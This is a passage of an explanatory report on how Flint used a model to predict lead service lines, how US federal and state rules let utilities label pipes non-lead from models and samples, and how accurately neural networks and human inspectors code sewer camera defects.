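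The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and local residents and pastors had sued the city and the state, and a 2017 settlement governed the replacements. In 2018 the plaintiffs asked Schwartz's team to analyse AECOM's results, and the state, which was paying for the work, said it would suspend payments. In February 2019 the city agreed to return to the model. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* lists the terms, which required the city to dig at up to 5,200 of the addresses most likely to have lead pipes before almost any others and to report its progress every month.

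### Why the published rates differ

Reports put the 2017 hit rate, the share of digs that found a hazardous line, at either 70% or about 80%. The lower figure covers every home where crews checked the line, including exploratory holes at homes the model was unsure about. In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019), Schwartz explains that the higher figure covers only homes where crews went to replace the line. Both figures appear in Abernethy and colleagues' data up to September 2017. By then, crews had checked lines at 6,506 homes and replaced 4,419 of them (68%), while 81.2% of replacement visits had found a hazardous line.

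The counts behind the 70% probably cover 2016 as well as 2017, although many accounts assign them to 2017 alone. Adding the 1,567 lines from 2018 gives 7,795, close to the total to date of 7,700 that NRDC's *City Misleads Flint Residents* gave in December 2018.

For 2018 the published rates are 15% and 21%. Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019) traces the 21% to an analysis filed in court before the year was over. Covering only part of the year could explain some of the gap but not all of it, because Webb and colleagues write that the rate stayed below 20% in every month of 2018. The analysts must also have counted digs differently. The 15% is easier to check because its numerator and denominator are both public.

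Webb and colleagues turn hit rates into money. Contractors in Flint received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that led to no replacement. Removing N hazardous lines at a hit rate of r takes N/r digs, of which N(1/r − 1) find nothing to replace, so the cost in dollars is:

C = 5000N + 3000N(1/r − 1)

For 100 replacements this gives:

| Hit rate | Digs | Digs with no replacement | Cost |
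|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 667 | 567 | $2.20 million |
| 21% | 476 | 376 | $1.63 million |
| 70% | 143 | 43 | $0.63 million |
| 80% | 125 | 25 | $0.58 million |

The choice between 70% and 80% therefore makes a difference of only about $54,000 per 100 replacements, less than a tenth of the difference between 15% and 21%.

The formula assumes that crews search by full excavation, but AECOM had planned to inspect lines more cheaply with hydrovac trucks first and send replacement crews only where the inspections found a hazardous line. At $250 a hole and a 15% hit rate, replacing 100 lines would have required 667 inspections and cost about $0.67 million in total, nearly as little as in 2017. But in mid-2018 the mayor, Karen Weaver, ended the hydrovac inspections, which left the city searching widely by full excavation, the more expensive method.

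The formula also assumes that the city stops digging once it has its 100 lines, but Flint ended up committed to checking every home with an active water account. If crews will eventually dig up every copper line, the order of work hardly affects the total cost, though it does affect how long people with lead pipes keep drinking water from them.

### How much credit the model deserves

Most of the evidence for the model comes from the people who built it. Members of the Flint team founded a company, BlueConduit, in 2019 to sell such predictions, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*. The comparison that Webb and colleagues published in 2020 lists only their university posts. Some of the company's figures look high. BlueConduit states that by 2019, after 20,000 excavations, the share of homes with hazardous lines was "verified" at about 50%. But NRDC's *Settlement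 Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019) gives about 8,000 replacements from 21,000 digs by March 2019, or 38%. The counts of digs and replacements are more trustworthy because the lawsuit required the city to publish them.

The drop from 70% to 15% overstates what the model contributed. Abernethy and colleagues concede that it had "less impact on the choice of replacement homes" than on the hydrovac inspections, because replacements involved more politics and logistics. Officials also relied on the age of houses, water tests, and where young children and old people lived. A map of old houses alone would surely have produced some of the 70%. The researchers compared their model with other statistical methods and with the crews' actual choices, but not with a simple list of the oldest houses, the kind of comparison that was so informative in Syracuse.

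By 2018 crews had also removed much of the lead that was easiest to find, so even a good method would have had a harder time than in 2017. The programme's final counts suggest that about one in four of the lines still unchecked at the start of 2018 was hazardous. Picking homes at random would therefore have given a hit rate of roughly 25%, and the 2018 programme did worse than that.

Comparing homes dug in the same year avoids most of these problems. In 2019 crews dug at homes both on and off the model's priority list. They found hazardous lines at 64% of the listed homes and 3% of the others, according to BlueConduit's *MLive*, a company page that summarises local news coverage. This is strong evidence that the model could separate homes more likely to have hazardous lines from those less likely to, although a simpler rule might have sorted many of them too.

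The 2018 digs accidentally tested something else, namely the size of the model's probabilities in places where it expected little lead. Webb and colleagues list the five precincts where AECOM's crews dug most:

| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

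The prediction for Precinct 48 was exactly right. In the other four precincts, the predictions imply about 190 hazardous lines, but crews found about 21. The model erred in the opposite direction in three precincts at the other end of the list, where it predicted a hit rate of about 85% and nearly all of the 74 digs found a hazardous line. So the model ranked precincts well, but its low probabilities were too high and its high ones too low. The layer that pulls estimates for precincts with few samples towards the city average could produce this pattern, though Webb and colleagues do not discuss the cause.

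The early forecast of the citywide total was also well above the final count. In 2016 the same researchers estimated that 29,100 lines needed replacing, or 52% of those serving 55,000 parcels, according to the City of Flint's *Number of Service Lines that Need Replacing in Flint Rises to 29,100*. The final count was 11,600 lines, or 36% of about 32,000 addresses. Flint's many vacant homes explain much of the gap between the totals, but probably not all of the gap between the percentages.

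### Neighbours passed over

Weaver told The Atlantic that residents would complain, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." Choosing homes by their individual scores inevitably means digging at some and skipping their neighbors. A map in a BlueConduit presentation (2022) shows Flint homes with a 91% chance of a hazardous line next to and across the street from homes with chances of 14% and 12%. The city responded by having crews dig at every house on selected blocks, and later at every active account. According to Wong, the city also did this because the administration did not want to tell a council member that there was no work in their district, and because residents were not going to trust a computer model.

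It is hard to blame them, since officials had dismissed their complaints about foul-smelling water, and a 14% chance of a lead pipe would do little to reassure a family with a baby. Digging shows for certain what a pipe is made of. By the end of 2018, 18,786 households knew their line was safe because crews had either found copper or replaced the pipe.

But the new approach also treated neighbourhoods unequally. In the first eight months of 2018, about a third of all digs were in the Second Ward and 4% were in the Fifth. People in the older central neighbourhoods, who were most likely to have lead pipes, waited while crews dug further out and found copper. Few of them could have known this, because residents could not look up the predictions for their own homes until 2020, when NRDC and the researchers put the known or predicted material of each line on a public map. A resident had asked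 for one, according to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*.

The 2019 agreement dealt with most of the conflict by having crews check the homes most likely to have lead pipes first and then all the rest. A resident with a low score could then expect a later visit instead of none. Schwartz supported checking every line.

### An override without a test

The city did record its reasons for one of its two big changes in 2018. In an August letter to the state, Mayor Weaver (2018) argued that hydrovac holes were too narrow to show whether a line was copper along its whole length. She listed six addresses where crews had found copper lines spliced to another metal, with dates and photographs. The evidence was thin, since hydrovac crews had themselves found three of the six, but the state could dispute it. The city could have tested the claim by fully excavating a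 random sample of the 873 lines that hydrovac crews had passed as copper at the property line.

Nothing comparable has surfaced for the decision to set the model aside. Bridge Michigan reported in 2018 that the city had stopped using the researchers' help "for reasons that remain unknown". That November, the state's lawyers alleged that the city had made a policy decision to stop prioritising homes likely to have lead pipes. Kim (2018), replying for the city, called the allegation "incorrect". The explanations about neighbours, council members and trust come mostly from interviews that Weaver and Wong gave after the hit rate had become a scandal. Since the two sides disagree about whether anyone made a decision, any decision was probably not properly recorded.

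The city may have had good reasons to overrule the model. The model's probabilities were too high in several precincts, and it did not account for whether residents would accept the result. But no one checked how well the replacement worked. AECOM could have sent crews to 200 addresses from the model's list and 200 from its own zones in the same month. If the hit rates had been close to 70% and 15%, the difference would have been obvious within weeks. Even without a trial, comparing finds with forecasts each month would have given the city reason to question the new method by spring. Instead, Schwartz's analysis reached the court on 1 October, after crews had spent most of a digging season in the wrong places.

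### The end of the programme

In 2020 the city again tried to depart from the agreed plan, this time by skipping almost all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods. It said the homes were too new to have lead lines. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them, and eight earlier digs there had found three. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) required the city to offer excavations at all of these homes. The judge ruled that the city could use the likelihood of finding lead to decide which homes to check first, but not to avoid checking the rest. Later American inventory rules had to specify when a prediction could replace a dig.

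By that October, crews had dug at 26,106 homes and replaced 9,736 lines, more than four-fifths of the eventual total. The rest took almost six more years, mostly because of problems that no ranking could solve. The city needed owners' permission to dig, and it repeatedly missed deadlines. According to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, a federal court found the city in contempt in March 2024, and in May the state moved to take over the remaining work. In the summer of 2025, crews finished the replacements that the settlement required.

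They then replaced roughly 500 more lines found during the work, and removed the last known active one on 31 July 2026. Michigan EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026), a release from the state's environment department, puts the total cost at roughly $140 million. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* gives the final tally for about 31,930 addresses. Crews replaced 11,600 lines, found 18,950 to be copper, and disconnected 1,380 from the water system because owners refused access or could not be found.

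Flint's water has met federal and state limits for lead since July 2016. Many residents still doubt that it is safe, according to Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026), and the city continues to hand out filters.

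## American rules for pipes classified by a model

Current American rules let a utility, with its state's approval, list a buried service line as "non-lead" because a model predicts it, even if nobody has seen the pipe. The label takes the home off the replacement list and ends the yearly notices that residents get while their pipe is lead or unknown. In Flint, by contrast, a low score in the end only moved a home further down the queue. If the label is wrong, the household goes on drinking water from a lead pipe and has no reason to buy a filter or ask for an inspection.

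### The federal rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the current rule, the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements (LCRI), in October 2024. Utilities must replace all lead service lines under their control, in most cases by the end of 2037. They must also replace galvanised steel lines that are or ever were downstream of a lead pipe, or that are now downstream of a pipe of unknown material. About 4 million lead lines remain, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*, which cites the agency's inventory data.

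Utilities could list service lines as unknown in their first inventories, which they filed in October 2024. According to EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), a fuller baseline inventory is due by 1 November 2027, yearly updates start in January 2029, and most utilities have until 31 December 2037 to identify every unknown line.

The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, has challenged the rule in court. Kutzing and McProud, in *Challenges to the LCRI*, report that a federal appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026, and they expect a ruling around spring 2027. The judges mostly asked whether a utility "controls" a pipe on private land merely because it can access the pipe. The rule stays in force in the meantime.

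Utilities have to test their non-lead labels, a step the rule calls validation. They start by putting non-lead lines into a validation pool. The pool excludes lines that records show were installed after a lead ban (the federal ban took effect in June 1988), lines that staff have already seen at two or more points, and replacements for old lead or galvanised lines. Any line that a model has labelled non-lead goes into the pool.

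The same requirement applies to any line labelled from older records. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024), the text of the final rule, explains that the agency had planned to exempt these lines but changed its mind because so many records were wrong. Besides Flint's records, the agency cites those from Washington, DC, where 20% of the lines listed as copper were lead, and from Pittsburgh, where only 63% of the records were accurate.

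The utility then picks lines from the pool at random and looks at the outside of each pipe in at least two places. If the homeowner owns part of the line, the utility must look at both its own part and the homeowner's. Staff can dig a small hole, open the meter pit or look at the pipe where it enters the building. If an owner refuses access, the utility randomly picks another line. A fact sheet from EPA (2024) sets the number of inspections at 20% of the pool if it has fewer than 1,500 lines, and at between 322 and 384 if it is larger.

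For most utilities the deadline is the end of 2034. One commenter called a deadline seven years into the programme "far too late", and EPA replied that this date leaves three years to fix any errors. But a household whose pipe is wrongly labelled in 2027 could wait seven years for even a small chance that someone will inspect it.

The rule sets no error rate at which a utility fails. A utility that finds a lead line in its sample must tell the state where the line was and how it had classified it, and then do whatever the state requires. Some commenters wanted the rule to prescribe specific remedies, but EPA left these to the states because a single wrong label calls for a different response than widespread errors.

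### The 2026 advice on AI

In August 2026 EPA published advice that encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, and states to allow them. It calls models "common-sense, low-burden, and scientifically sound" and links them to the administration's aim of making the United States the world's AI capital. The advice isn't binding, and a utility still needs the approval of its primacy agency, usually the state drinking-water regulator.

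Some methods the advice counts as models are very simple. For example, a utility may inspect a random sample of its lines of unknown material and, if it finds no lead, may ask the state to let it label the rest non-lead. It can also do this one neighbourhood at a time, such as on an estate that one builder put up in a few years.

McGrath (2026), in *EPA's new LCRI tips documents*, welcomed the advice as "a direct endorsement" of predictive modelling. McGrath was writing for BlueConduit, which sells such models. According to Willson (2026), in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*, environmental critics argue that the new federal guidance dwells on the obstacles utilities face and offers work-arounds that could delay replacement.

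The advice also promotes a waiver for utilities that checked their model by inspecting a random sample before November 2027. They can ask the state to accept those inspections as validation, provided they were at least as strict as those the federal rules require. This is sensible because digging twice to answer the same question wastes money. But inspections that satisfied a state may fall short of the federal standard. North Carolina, for instance, asks a utility with 1,500 unknown lines to inspect 306 and accepts inspection at a single point on each, while federal validation of 1,500 lines requires inspecting 322 at two points each.

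### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a utility has 10,000 unknown lines, inspects 300 of them at random and finds no lead. If a share p of all the lines were lead, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1%, or about 100 lines in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean inspections gives approximately the same bound. The actual number of lead lines may be lower, even zero, but if it were much higher than 100, a sample this clean would come up less than one time in 20.

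| Lead lines among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random inspections find none |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

A sample that finds no lead is thus good evidence against widespread lead, but it does little to rule out a few dozen lead pipes. Families served by those pipes would have them wrongly labeled as non-lead.

The federal sample sizes come from a different calculation. In a technical support document, EPA (2024) describes adapting a method from Michigan for estimating a proportion. The standard formula for a pool of N lines is:

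n = N z² p(1 − p) / [d²(N − 1) + z² p(1 − p)]

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected proportion and d is the margin of error. The agency set p at 0.5, which gives the largest sample, because it had too little data for a better estimate. With a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 370 inspections for 10,000 lines, one fewer than the federal table. The five-point margin applies when about half the lines are lead, so it is of little use for a pool of pipes believed to be lead-free. The sample gives a tighter limit when inspectors find no lead. If all 384 inspections in a large pool find none, the upper bound on the share of lead lines is about 0.8%.

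The 20% rule for small utilities is weaker. When a utility inspects a fifth of its lines, it has an 80% chance of missing any given lead line and about a 5.5% chance of missing all of 13 lead lines (0.8¹³). So even in a small pool, a utility that finds no lead could still have about a dozen lead lines. A dozen is just over 1% of a pool of 1,000, but 12% of a pool of 100.

Under the North Carolina Public Water Supply Section's *Service Line Inventory Statistical Methods and Predictive Modeling Guidance for North Carolina* (2024), utilities that find no lead should state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of their lines contain it. But a town with 500 unknown lines has to inspect only 100 of them, which is too few to support that claim. If none of those contains lead, up to 13 of the other 400, or about 3%, could still contain it at the same confidence level.

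Validation may also provide little evidence about the model's accuracy, because the pool includes lines labelled by other methods. Suppose a utility labelled 9,000 lines as non-lead from old records and 1,000 from a model. A random sample of 371 would contain about 37 of the model's lines. Even if none of those 37 were lead, the upper bound on the share of lead lines among the model's 1,000 would be nearly 8%.

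### Samples that are not random

All these bounds depend on every line having the same chance of inspection. If 9,000 of the 10,000 lines were in post-war suburbs with no lead and 1,000 were in an old town centre where one in five is lead, the town would have 200 lead lines. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly find at least one.

Now suppose the utility uses 300 lines that its crews saw while replacing meters in suburbs that have no lead lines. The crews find no lead, and the formula still gives an upper bound of 1%, half the true rate. Inspecting more lines in the same suburbs would increase the error, since 3,000 lead-free lines would put the bound at 0.1%.

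The pipes that a utility's crews have examined are a convenience sample. Crews mostly see pipes that leak or need a new meter, and those may not be typical. In an invented example in the federal advice, a chief operator signs a statement that he has examined over 200 service lines in 23 years and never found lead, and three colleagues report the same for about 300 more. The state accepts the statement as grounds for labelling every line non-lead, but the utility must still inspect a random 20% of the lines at two points each.

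Even a properly drawn sample can mislead if pavement or reluctant landlords keep crews from inspecting the chosen sites. If crews in the imaginary town could reach only one in ten of the old-centre lines and substituted random picks for the rest, the chance of finding no lead would rise from about 0.2% to about 50%. The federal rule allows such substitutions, but Kentucky Division of Water's *Guidance for Using a Statistical Method to Complete a Service Line Inventory* sets stricter conditions. Utilities there must list in advance the reasons for skipping a site, take replacements strictly in the order of the random list, and have a plan for old downtown areas under pavement. Kentucky also rejects samples made up of sites that a utility had inspected before it decided to use statistics.

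States disagree about whether the sample should include newer homes. Massachusetts excludes lines installed after 1986 because they are already known to be lead-free. Kentucky urges utilities to include buildings from after its 1988 lead ban as a kind of control group. If half of 300 inspections are at such homes, only 150 cover older lines, and the upper bound for those lines doubles to 2%.

### How three states limit predictions

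Since July 2025, Massachusetts has required utilities to get written approval before they begin any modelling. The current version of the rules appears to be *Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025), which the state's Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) updated that September. Utilities must first try records and other approved methods. A marked-up copy from July, MassDEP's *Statistical and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025), calls predictive modelling "a last resort". The September version omits the phrase but still requires utilities to try the other methods first. MassDEP's April 2026 letter, *Reminders of Statistical Analysis Requirements* (2026), adds that utilities may not treat modelled lines as non-lead, or tell customers that the lines are non-lead, until the department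 has accepted the results.

Massachusetts distinguishes statistical analysis from predictive modeling. In statistical analysis, a utility inspects a random sample of lines and, if it finds no lead, treats the remaining lines as lead-free too. A single lead line in the sample normally rules out this method. The utility can then use a predictive model, which gives each line its own probability of being lead. But a utility that finds only a few lead lines may have too few examples to train the model, and MassDEP warns that it would then be "in 'limbo'", unable to use either method.

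Massachusetts also bars utilities from training or testing a model on another utility's data, which puts small towns at a disadvantage. Laven found that water-main models trained on other utilities' records ranked pipes as well as models trained on local records. However, a non-lead label depends on the probability itself, not just the ranking, and that probability varies with what each town's plumbers installed.

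Utilities must record a line as lead if it has an 80% or higher chance of being lead, and may record it as "Unknown, definitely does not contain lead or galvanized" if the chance is 15% or lower. "Definitely" overstates the certainty, since such a line can still have a one-in-seven chance of being lead. Lines in between stay unknown, and their residents get a letter stating the likelihood of lead. North Carolina sets the cut-off for a non-lead label at 10%.

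Massachusetts can withdraw the predictions after approving them. If more than 1% of the labels from statistical analysis turn out to be wrong, or more than 5% of those from a predictive model, all the lines labelled by that method go back to unknown. The guidance requires this in one place, but elsewhere says only that the department "may require" it for predictive models.

This is a good safeguard because one wrong label is evidence about all the others from the same method. It also discourages utilities from relying too heavily on the 15% cut-off. If a well-calibrated model gave each of 1,000 lines a 14% chance of being lead, the utility could label them all non-lead, but about 140 of the labels would be wrong, nearly three times the limit.

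How well the safeguard works depends on whether the 1% limit applies to all lines labeled non-lead or only to those that crews have checked, and the guidance leaves this unclear. Suppose a bad sample led a utility to label 10,000 lines non-lead when 200 were lead. EPA estimates that routine work could expose up to 6% to 8% of a utility's lines each year, so crews would find perhaps 12 to 16 of the lead ones. Under the first reading, they would have to find more than 100 lead lines to exceed the limit, which would take six to eight years. Under the second, the utility would probably exceed it in the first year.

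The state also limits the number of homes at risk from galvanised pipes. In an example from MassDEP (2025), a utility finds 15 galvanised lines in 500 inspections, or 3%, and has 2,000 modelled lines that would need replacing if they were galvanised. Applying the 3% rate to those lines gives an estimate of 60 hazardous ones. The state rejects the analysis because both figures exceed its limits of 2.5% and 25 lines. MassDEP calls 60 the highest number to expect, but it is the middle estimate, and the 95% upper bound is around 90.

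North Carolina requires utilities to get a proposal approved before they use a model. They must show that their inspected lines match all the unknown ones, for instance in age or location, and provide evidence of the model's performance, such as its AUC or a calibration curve. If even one line labelled non-lead turns out to be hazardous, the utility must re-evaluate its method and propose a solution to the state.

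Kentucky's method is for utilities with no known lead lines. If any inspection finds lead, the utility may not record its remaining unknown lines as non-lead and must consult the state. Kentucky also has utilities write to every household whose line was labelled non-lead from statistics alone and offer to inspect the pipe on request. Both states' documents predate the final federal rule, and the Kentucky Division of Water notes that its own may change as a result.

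### Fewer digs or more certainty

The main argument for models is that they save money and time. At $250 a hole, the low price for vacuum digging in Flint, inspecting 10,000 lines would cost $2.5 million, while inspecting a sample of 371 would cost about $93,000. A utility could use the difference to replace lead pipes years sooner. Models can also be more reliable than the old records many utilities would otherwise use. If a fifth of a city's cards marked "copper" are wrong, such a card is less trustworthy than a label from a model that gives a line a 5% chance of lead.

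The advantage of inspection is that it shows what a particular household's pipe is made of, although checking two points can miss a length of lead between them. It may also cost less than the $2.5 million figure. EPA estimates that meter changes, repairs and main replacements could expose 60% to 80% of a utility's lines within ten years without any special digging. That estimate is probably optimistic, because crews will sometimes visit the same line twice and do not see the pipe at every meter change.

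How a utility uses a model matters more than how sophisticated the model is. A March 2025 fact sheet from EPA researchers presents models as a complementary tool for finding the lines most likely to be lead, so that communities can deal with those first. If a utility instead uses a model's score to decide that a line needs no further investigation, only a random check is likely to reveal a mistake.

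The safest way to use predictions as labels is to draw a separate random sample from the lines the model has cleared. MassDEP strongly recommends that utilities inspect 20% to 25% of predicted lines, far more than federal validation requires in a large system. If a utility with 10,000 cleared lines inspected a random quarter of them and found no lead, the upper bound on the number of lead lines among them would fall from about 100 to about 10. The 2,500 inspections would cost $625,000 at Flint's price.

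## Software that reads sewer camera footage

A utility can see inside most of its sewers without digging. An inspector lowers a camera on a small tractor into a manhole, drives it to the next manhole and records a standard code for each defect on the video. Water companies spend over £20 million a year inspecting their sewer networks, according to *Ofwat Innovation Challenge*, a case study by the British water consultancy WRc. Software that finds and codes the defects could make this work faster, but developers train it on the codes that inspectors recorded, and inspectors miss many defects.

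### From video to repair budget

European inspectors use codes such as BAB for a crack, with extra letters for details like its direction. A formula then turns all the codes for one pipe, meaning the stretch between two manholes, into a condition grade. Caradot, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of uncertainties in sewer condition assessment*, applied an adapted French formula to the German city of Braunschweig. It multiplies each defect's length l by a severity G, adds up the results and divides by the pipe's length L:

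D = Σ(lᵢ × Gᵢ) / L

Three thresholds on D define four grades, from grade 1, the best, to grade 4, which calls for immediate repair. A few defects set the grade regardless of D. A collapse, for example, always gives grade 4.

Engineers use the grades to decide which pipes to repair first. Caradot and colleagues cite a review of 150 Dutch sewer replacement projects in which operators used camera inspections in 60% and pipe age in 30%. The camera shows only the pipe's inside surface, so it cannot reveal a hole in the soil behind the pipe or measure the wall's strength.

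A grade combines several defects, so software that recognises each defect correctly must still combine them into a grade. *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) proposes predicting the defect codes first and then combining them through explicit rules. An engineer who doubts a grade can then trace it back to particular codes, which is harder when a neural network predicts severity directly from an image.

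### How often inspectors get it wrong

*The consistency of visual sewer inspection data* (Dirksen, Clemens and colleagues, 2011) compared inspectors' judgements using exam results from training courses, records from everyday work and repeated readings of the same inspection results. Inspectors missed about 25% of the defects that were present, but reported defects that weren't there only a few per cent of the time. They had more trouble choosing the right code for a defect. According to Caradot and colleagues' summary of the study, more than half of the observations were wrong when errors in the description were counted too.

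This can give the same sewer different grades at different inspections. In an earlier study of another German city, over half the sewers changed grade between inspections, although some had probably deteriorated in the meantime. Caradot and colleagues tried to exclude real changes in condition by leaving out repaired pipes and using only pairs of inspections within three years of each other. Of the remaining pipes, about 890 in total, more than a third received a different grade the second time. Thirty-one moved between the best and worst grades, 18 of them from worst to best.

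When two inspections disagree, nobody knows which was right. Caradot and colleagues therefore assumed that each pipe has a true grade and that the two inspections err independently. If Rₖ pipes are truly in grade k, and P(i|k) is the chance that an inspection puts such a pipe in grade i, the number graded i and then j should be about:

Nᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ Rₖ × P(i|k) × P(j|k)

They then searched for values that reproduced the observed counts. By this estimate, human inspections put 79% of the worst pipes in the worst grade (the recall) and gave the other 21% a better one. Only 68% of the pipes given the worst grade belonged there (the precision).

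These estimates are uncertain because the calculation has 15 unknowns and only 10 equations, so other error rates could fit the counts equally well. However, the 79% figure varied little over 50 runs from different starting values.

The errors largely cancelled out across the whole city. Inspections put 14% of pipes in the worst grade, compared with an estimated true share of 12%. The grades are therefore much more reliable for setting a total repair budget than for choosing which pipes to repair.

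### Training a classifier on inspectors' codes

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. It gives each picture a separate score for each type of defect, since one frame can show both roots and a crack. Developers train it on labelled images, adjusting the numbers step by step to bring its scores closer to the labels.

The best-known public collection of sewer images is *Sewer-ML* (Haurum and Moeslund, 2021), which contains 1.3 million images from 75,618 inspection videos made by three Danish utilities. The labels cover 17 kinds of defects and pipe features. Haurum and Moeslund kept all images from each video together when they split the data for training and testing.

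The collection has 123 normal images for each image of the rarest type of defect. To help networks learn to detect rare defects, Haurum and Moeslund multiplied the penalty for missing each type by the ratio of images without it to images with it. The multiplier is about 22 for cracks, breaks and collapses, which share one label.

The multiplier also changes what a score means. If the true chance of a defect is p and the multiplier is w, the network minimises its expected penalty by giving a score q for which:

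q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

When w is 22, a score of 50% corresponds to a true chance of about 4%. The benchmark counted any score above 50% as a detection, so its networks predictably produced many false alarms. One of the best had a recall of 84% and a precision of 42% over all types.

Haurum and Moeslund considered this a reasonable trade, because someone will check a reported defect before the utility renovates a pipe, while a missed defect may go unnoticed. Their measure, F2, favours recall:

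F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The F2 score combines precision (P) and recall (R), giving more weight to recall. A precision of 42% with a recall of 84% gives an F2 of 70%, but swapping the two figures gives 47%. The overall score averages the F2 for each defect type, weighted by economic importance, from 1.0 for cracks, breaks and collapses to 0.08 for settled deposits. The best method in 2021 scored 55%. It did badly on the two types with the highest weights, partly because fine roots look like cracks.

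Some of the Sewer-ML labels are wrong. In *Self-supervised learning for multi-label sewer defect classification*, Yildizli, Jia and colleagues (2026) chose 4,202 images to avoid obvious labelling errors but still found mistakes, including a visible crack labelled as no defect. They did not estimate an overall error rate. Inspectors did not cause all of these errors, because Haurum and Moeslund gave each image the codes recorded up to a metre further along the pipe, even though the camera might have been pointing elsewhere.

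Wrong labels distort testing as well as training. Suppose test footage contains 100 defects, but inspectors labelled only 75. A network that finds all 100 will appear to have raised 25 false alarms, while one that finds only the 75 labelled defects will get a perfect score. Sewer-ML scores therefore measure agreement with Danish inspectors, which only partly reflects how well a network finds defects.

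Jang and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Data Quality on CNN-Based Sewer Defect Detection*, measured the effect of bad training images. They found that 102 of 4,000 Korean images had wrong labels or showed more than one defect. Removing these raised accuracy from 69% to 72.5%, and increasing their number to 250 cut it to 62%. The improvement is only 14 of the 400 test images, so it could be luck, but the larger drop is more convincing.

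### The best recent scores

*Vision Transformer-Based Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Multi-Label Sewer Defect Classification* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported the top score on the public Sewer-ML leaderboard, 65.7%, against 58.1% for the runner-up. Another of the team's networks, about a twentieth of the size, did just as well. This suggests that bigger networks alone won't improve scores much further, and errors in the labels may be one reason. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so Fang and colleagues could not analyse the test errors by defect type, and it is unclear whether the gain extends to cracks.

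A utility buying such software needs to know how it performs on its own pipes and cameras. Fang and colleagues also reached 96% accuracy on images from a different device, an inspection capsule, but only after retraining the network on 2,353 images from the capsule. They reported the best result from repeated checks on the same 1,177 test images. They say it is an open question how the network would perform in other cities and on other equipment, and Yildizli and colleagues leave tests on other collections to future work.

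Older evidence suggests that good results may not carry over. A 2019 classifier by Hassan and colleagues was 96% accurate on its developers' own images, which showed six defect types and no normal pipes. When Haurum and Moeslund retrained the same design on Sewer-ML, it scored 13% and failed to identify any normal pipes. The Danish test was much harder, so the design had not necessarily got worse at its original task. But a buyer who had seen only the 96% figure would have been badly misled about how well the design would work on other footage.

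Britain has a newer collection of about 27,000 images from seven utilities, which WRc says operate 72% of the country's sewers. WRc's engineers checked the existing codes by hand and corrected the wrong ones. In *A Deep Learning Benchmark Analysis of the Publicly Available WRc Dataset*, George, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) trained three standard networks to sort some of these images into 13 types. The networks' top prediction was correct for 62% to 67% of the test images, and the correct type was among their top three predictions for 87% to 90%.

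The networks often confused cracks with fractures, which in British coding are cracks that have visibly opened. Merging these and other similar types raised accuracy to between 72% and 77% but discarded distinctions that an engineer may need for the grade. The original scores may also be slightly too high. George and colleagues copied some images to enlarge two small classes, apparently before splitting the data at random, so copies of the same image could be in both the training and test sets. The random split also means that they did not test the networks on images from a utility absent from training.

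### What South West Water has published

South West Water, which serves Devon and Cornwall, is trying out defect-detection software on its own footage. The idea came from Joshua Myrans, now a data scientist at the company, whose doctoral thesis was *Automated analysis of sewer CCTV surveys* (2019). In April 2022 the University of Exeter announced in *Landmark new technology to improve efficiency of sewer system surveys* that the tool could detect faults with 90% accuracy. The announcement does not explain how the developers measured this or whether the software had been trained on footage of the test pipes.

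The Water Network's trade report *Inroads in sewer system efficiency with first-of-its-kind machine learning* gives a detection rate of over 90% and a type classification rate of 70% for the 18 most common faults. If the 70% applies to detected faults, the tool would find and correctly name about 63 of every 100. That looks better than the inspectors' performance in Dirksen and colleagues' study, but the figures leave out rare faults, and the developers presumably treated inspectors' codes as the right answers.

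The 2022 announcement also gives no false-alarm rate, and a 90% detection rate means little without one. Suppose a tool catches 90% of frames with a defect and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In Sewer-ML, where 47% of images have a defect or feature label, 89% of its flags would be correct. But Haurum and Moeslund describe another collection, sampled every five centimetres along the pipe, in which only 0.8% of images showed defects. There, about 7% of the same tool's flags would be correct.

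More recent accounts of the trial, the University of Exeter's *Researchers develop AI to help South West Water detect pipeline problems* and the BBC's *AI trial cuts sewage pollution, water firm says*, include no figures for how accurately the tool reads footage. South West Water's estimate of about 200 prevented pollution incidents is for its sewer level sensors. The company contributed to WRc's image library, so it could test its tool on images from the other six utilities and publish the results, provided the developers had not trained the tool on those images.

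### One missed fracture and one false one

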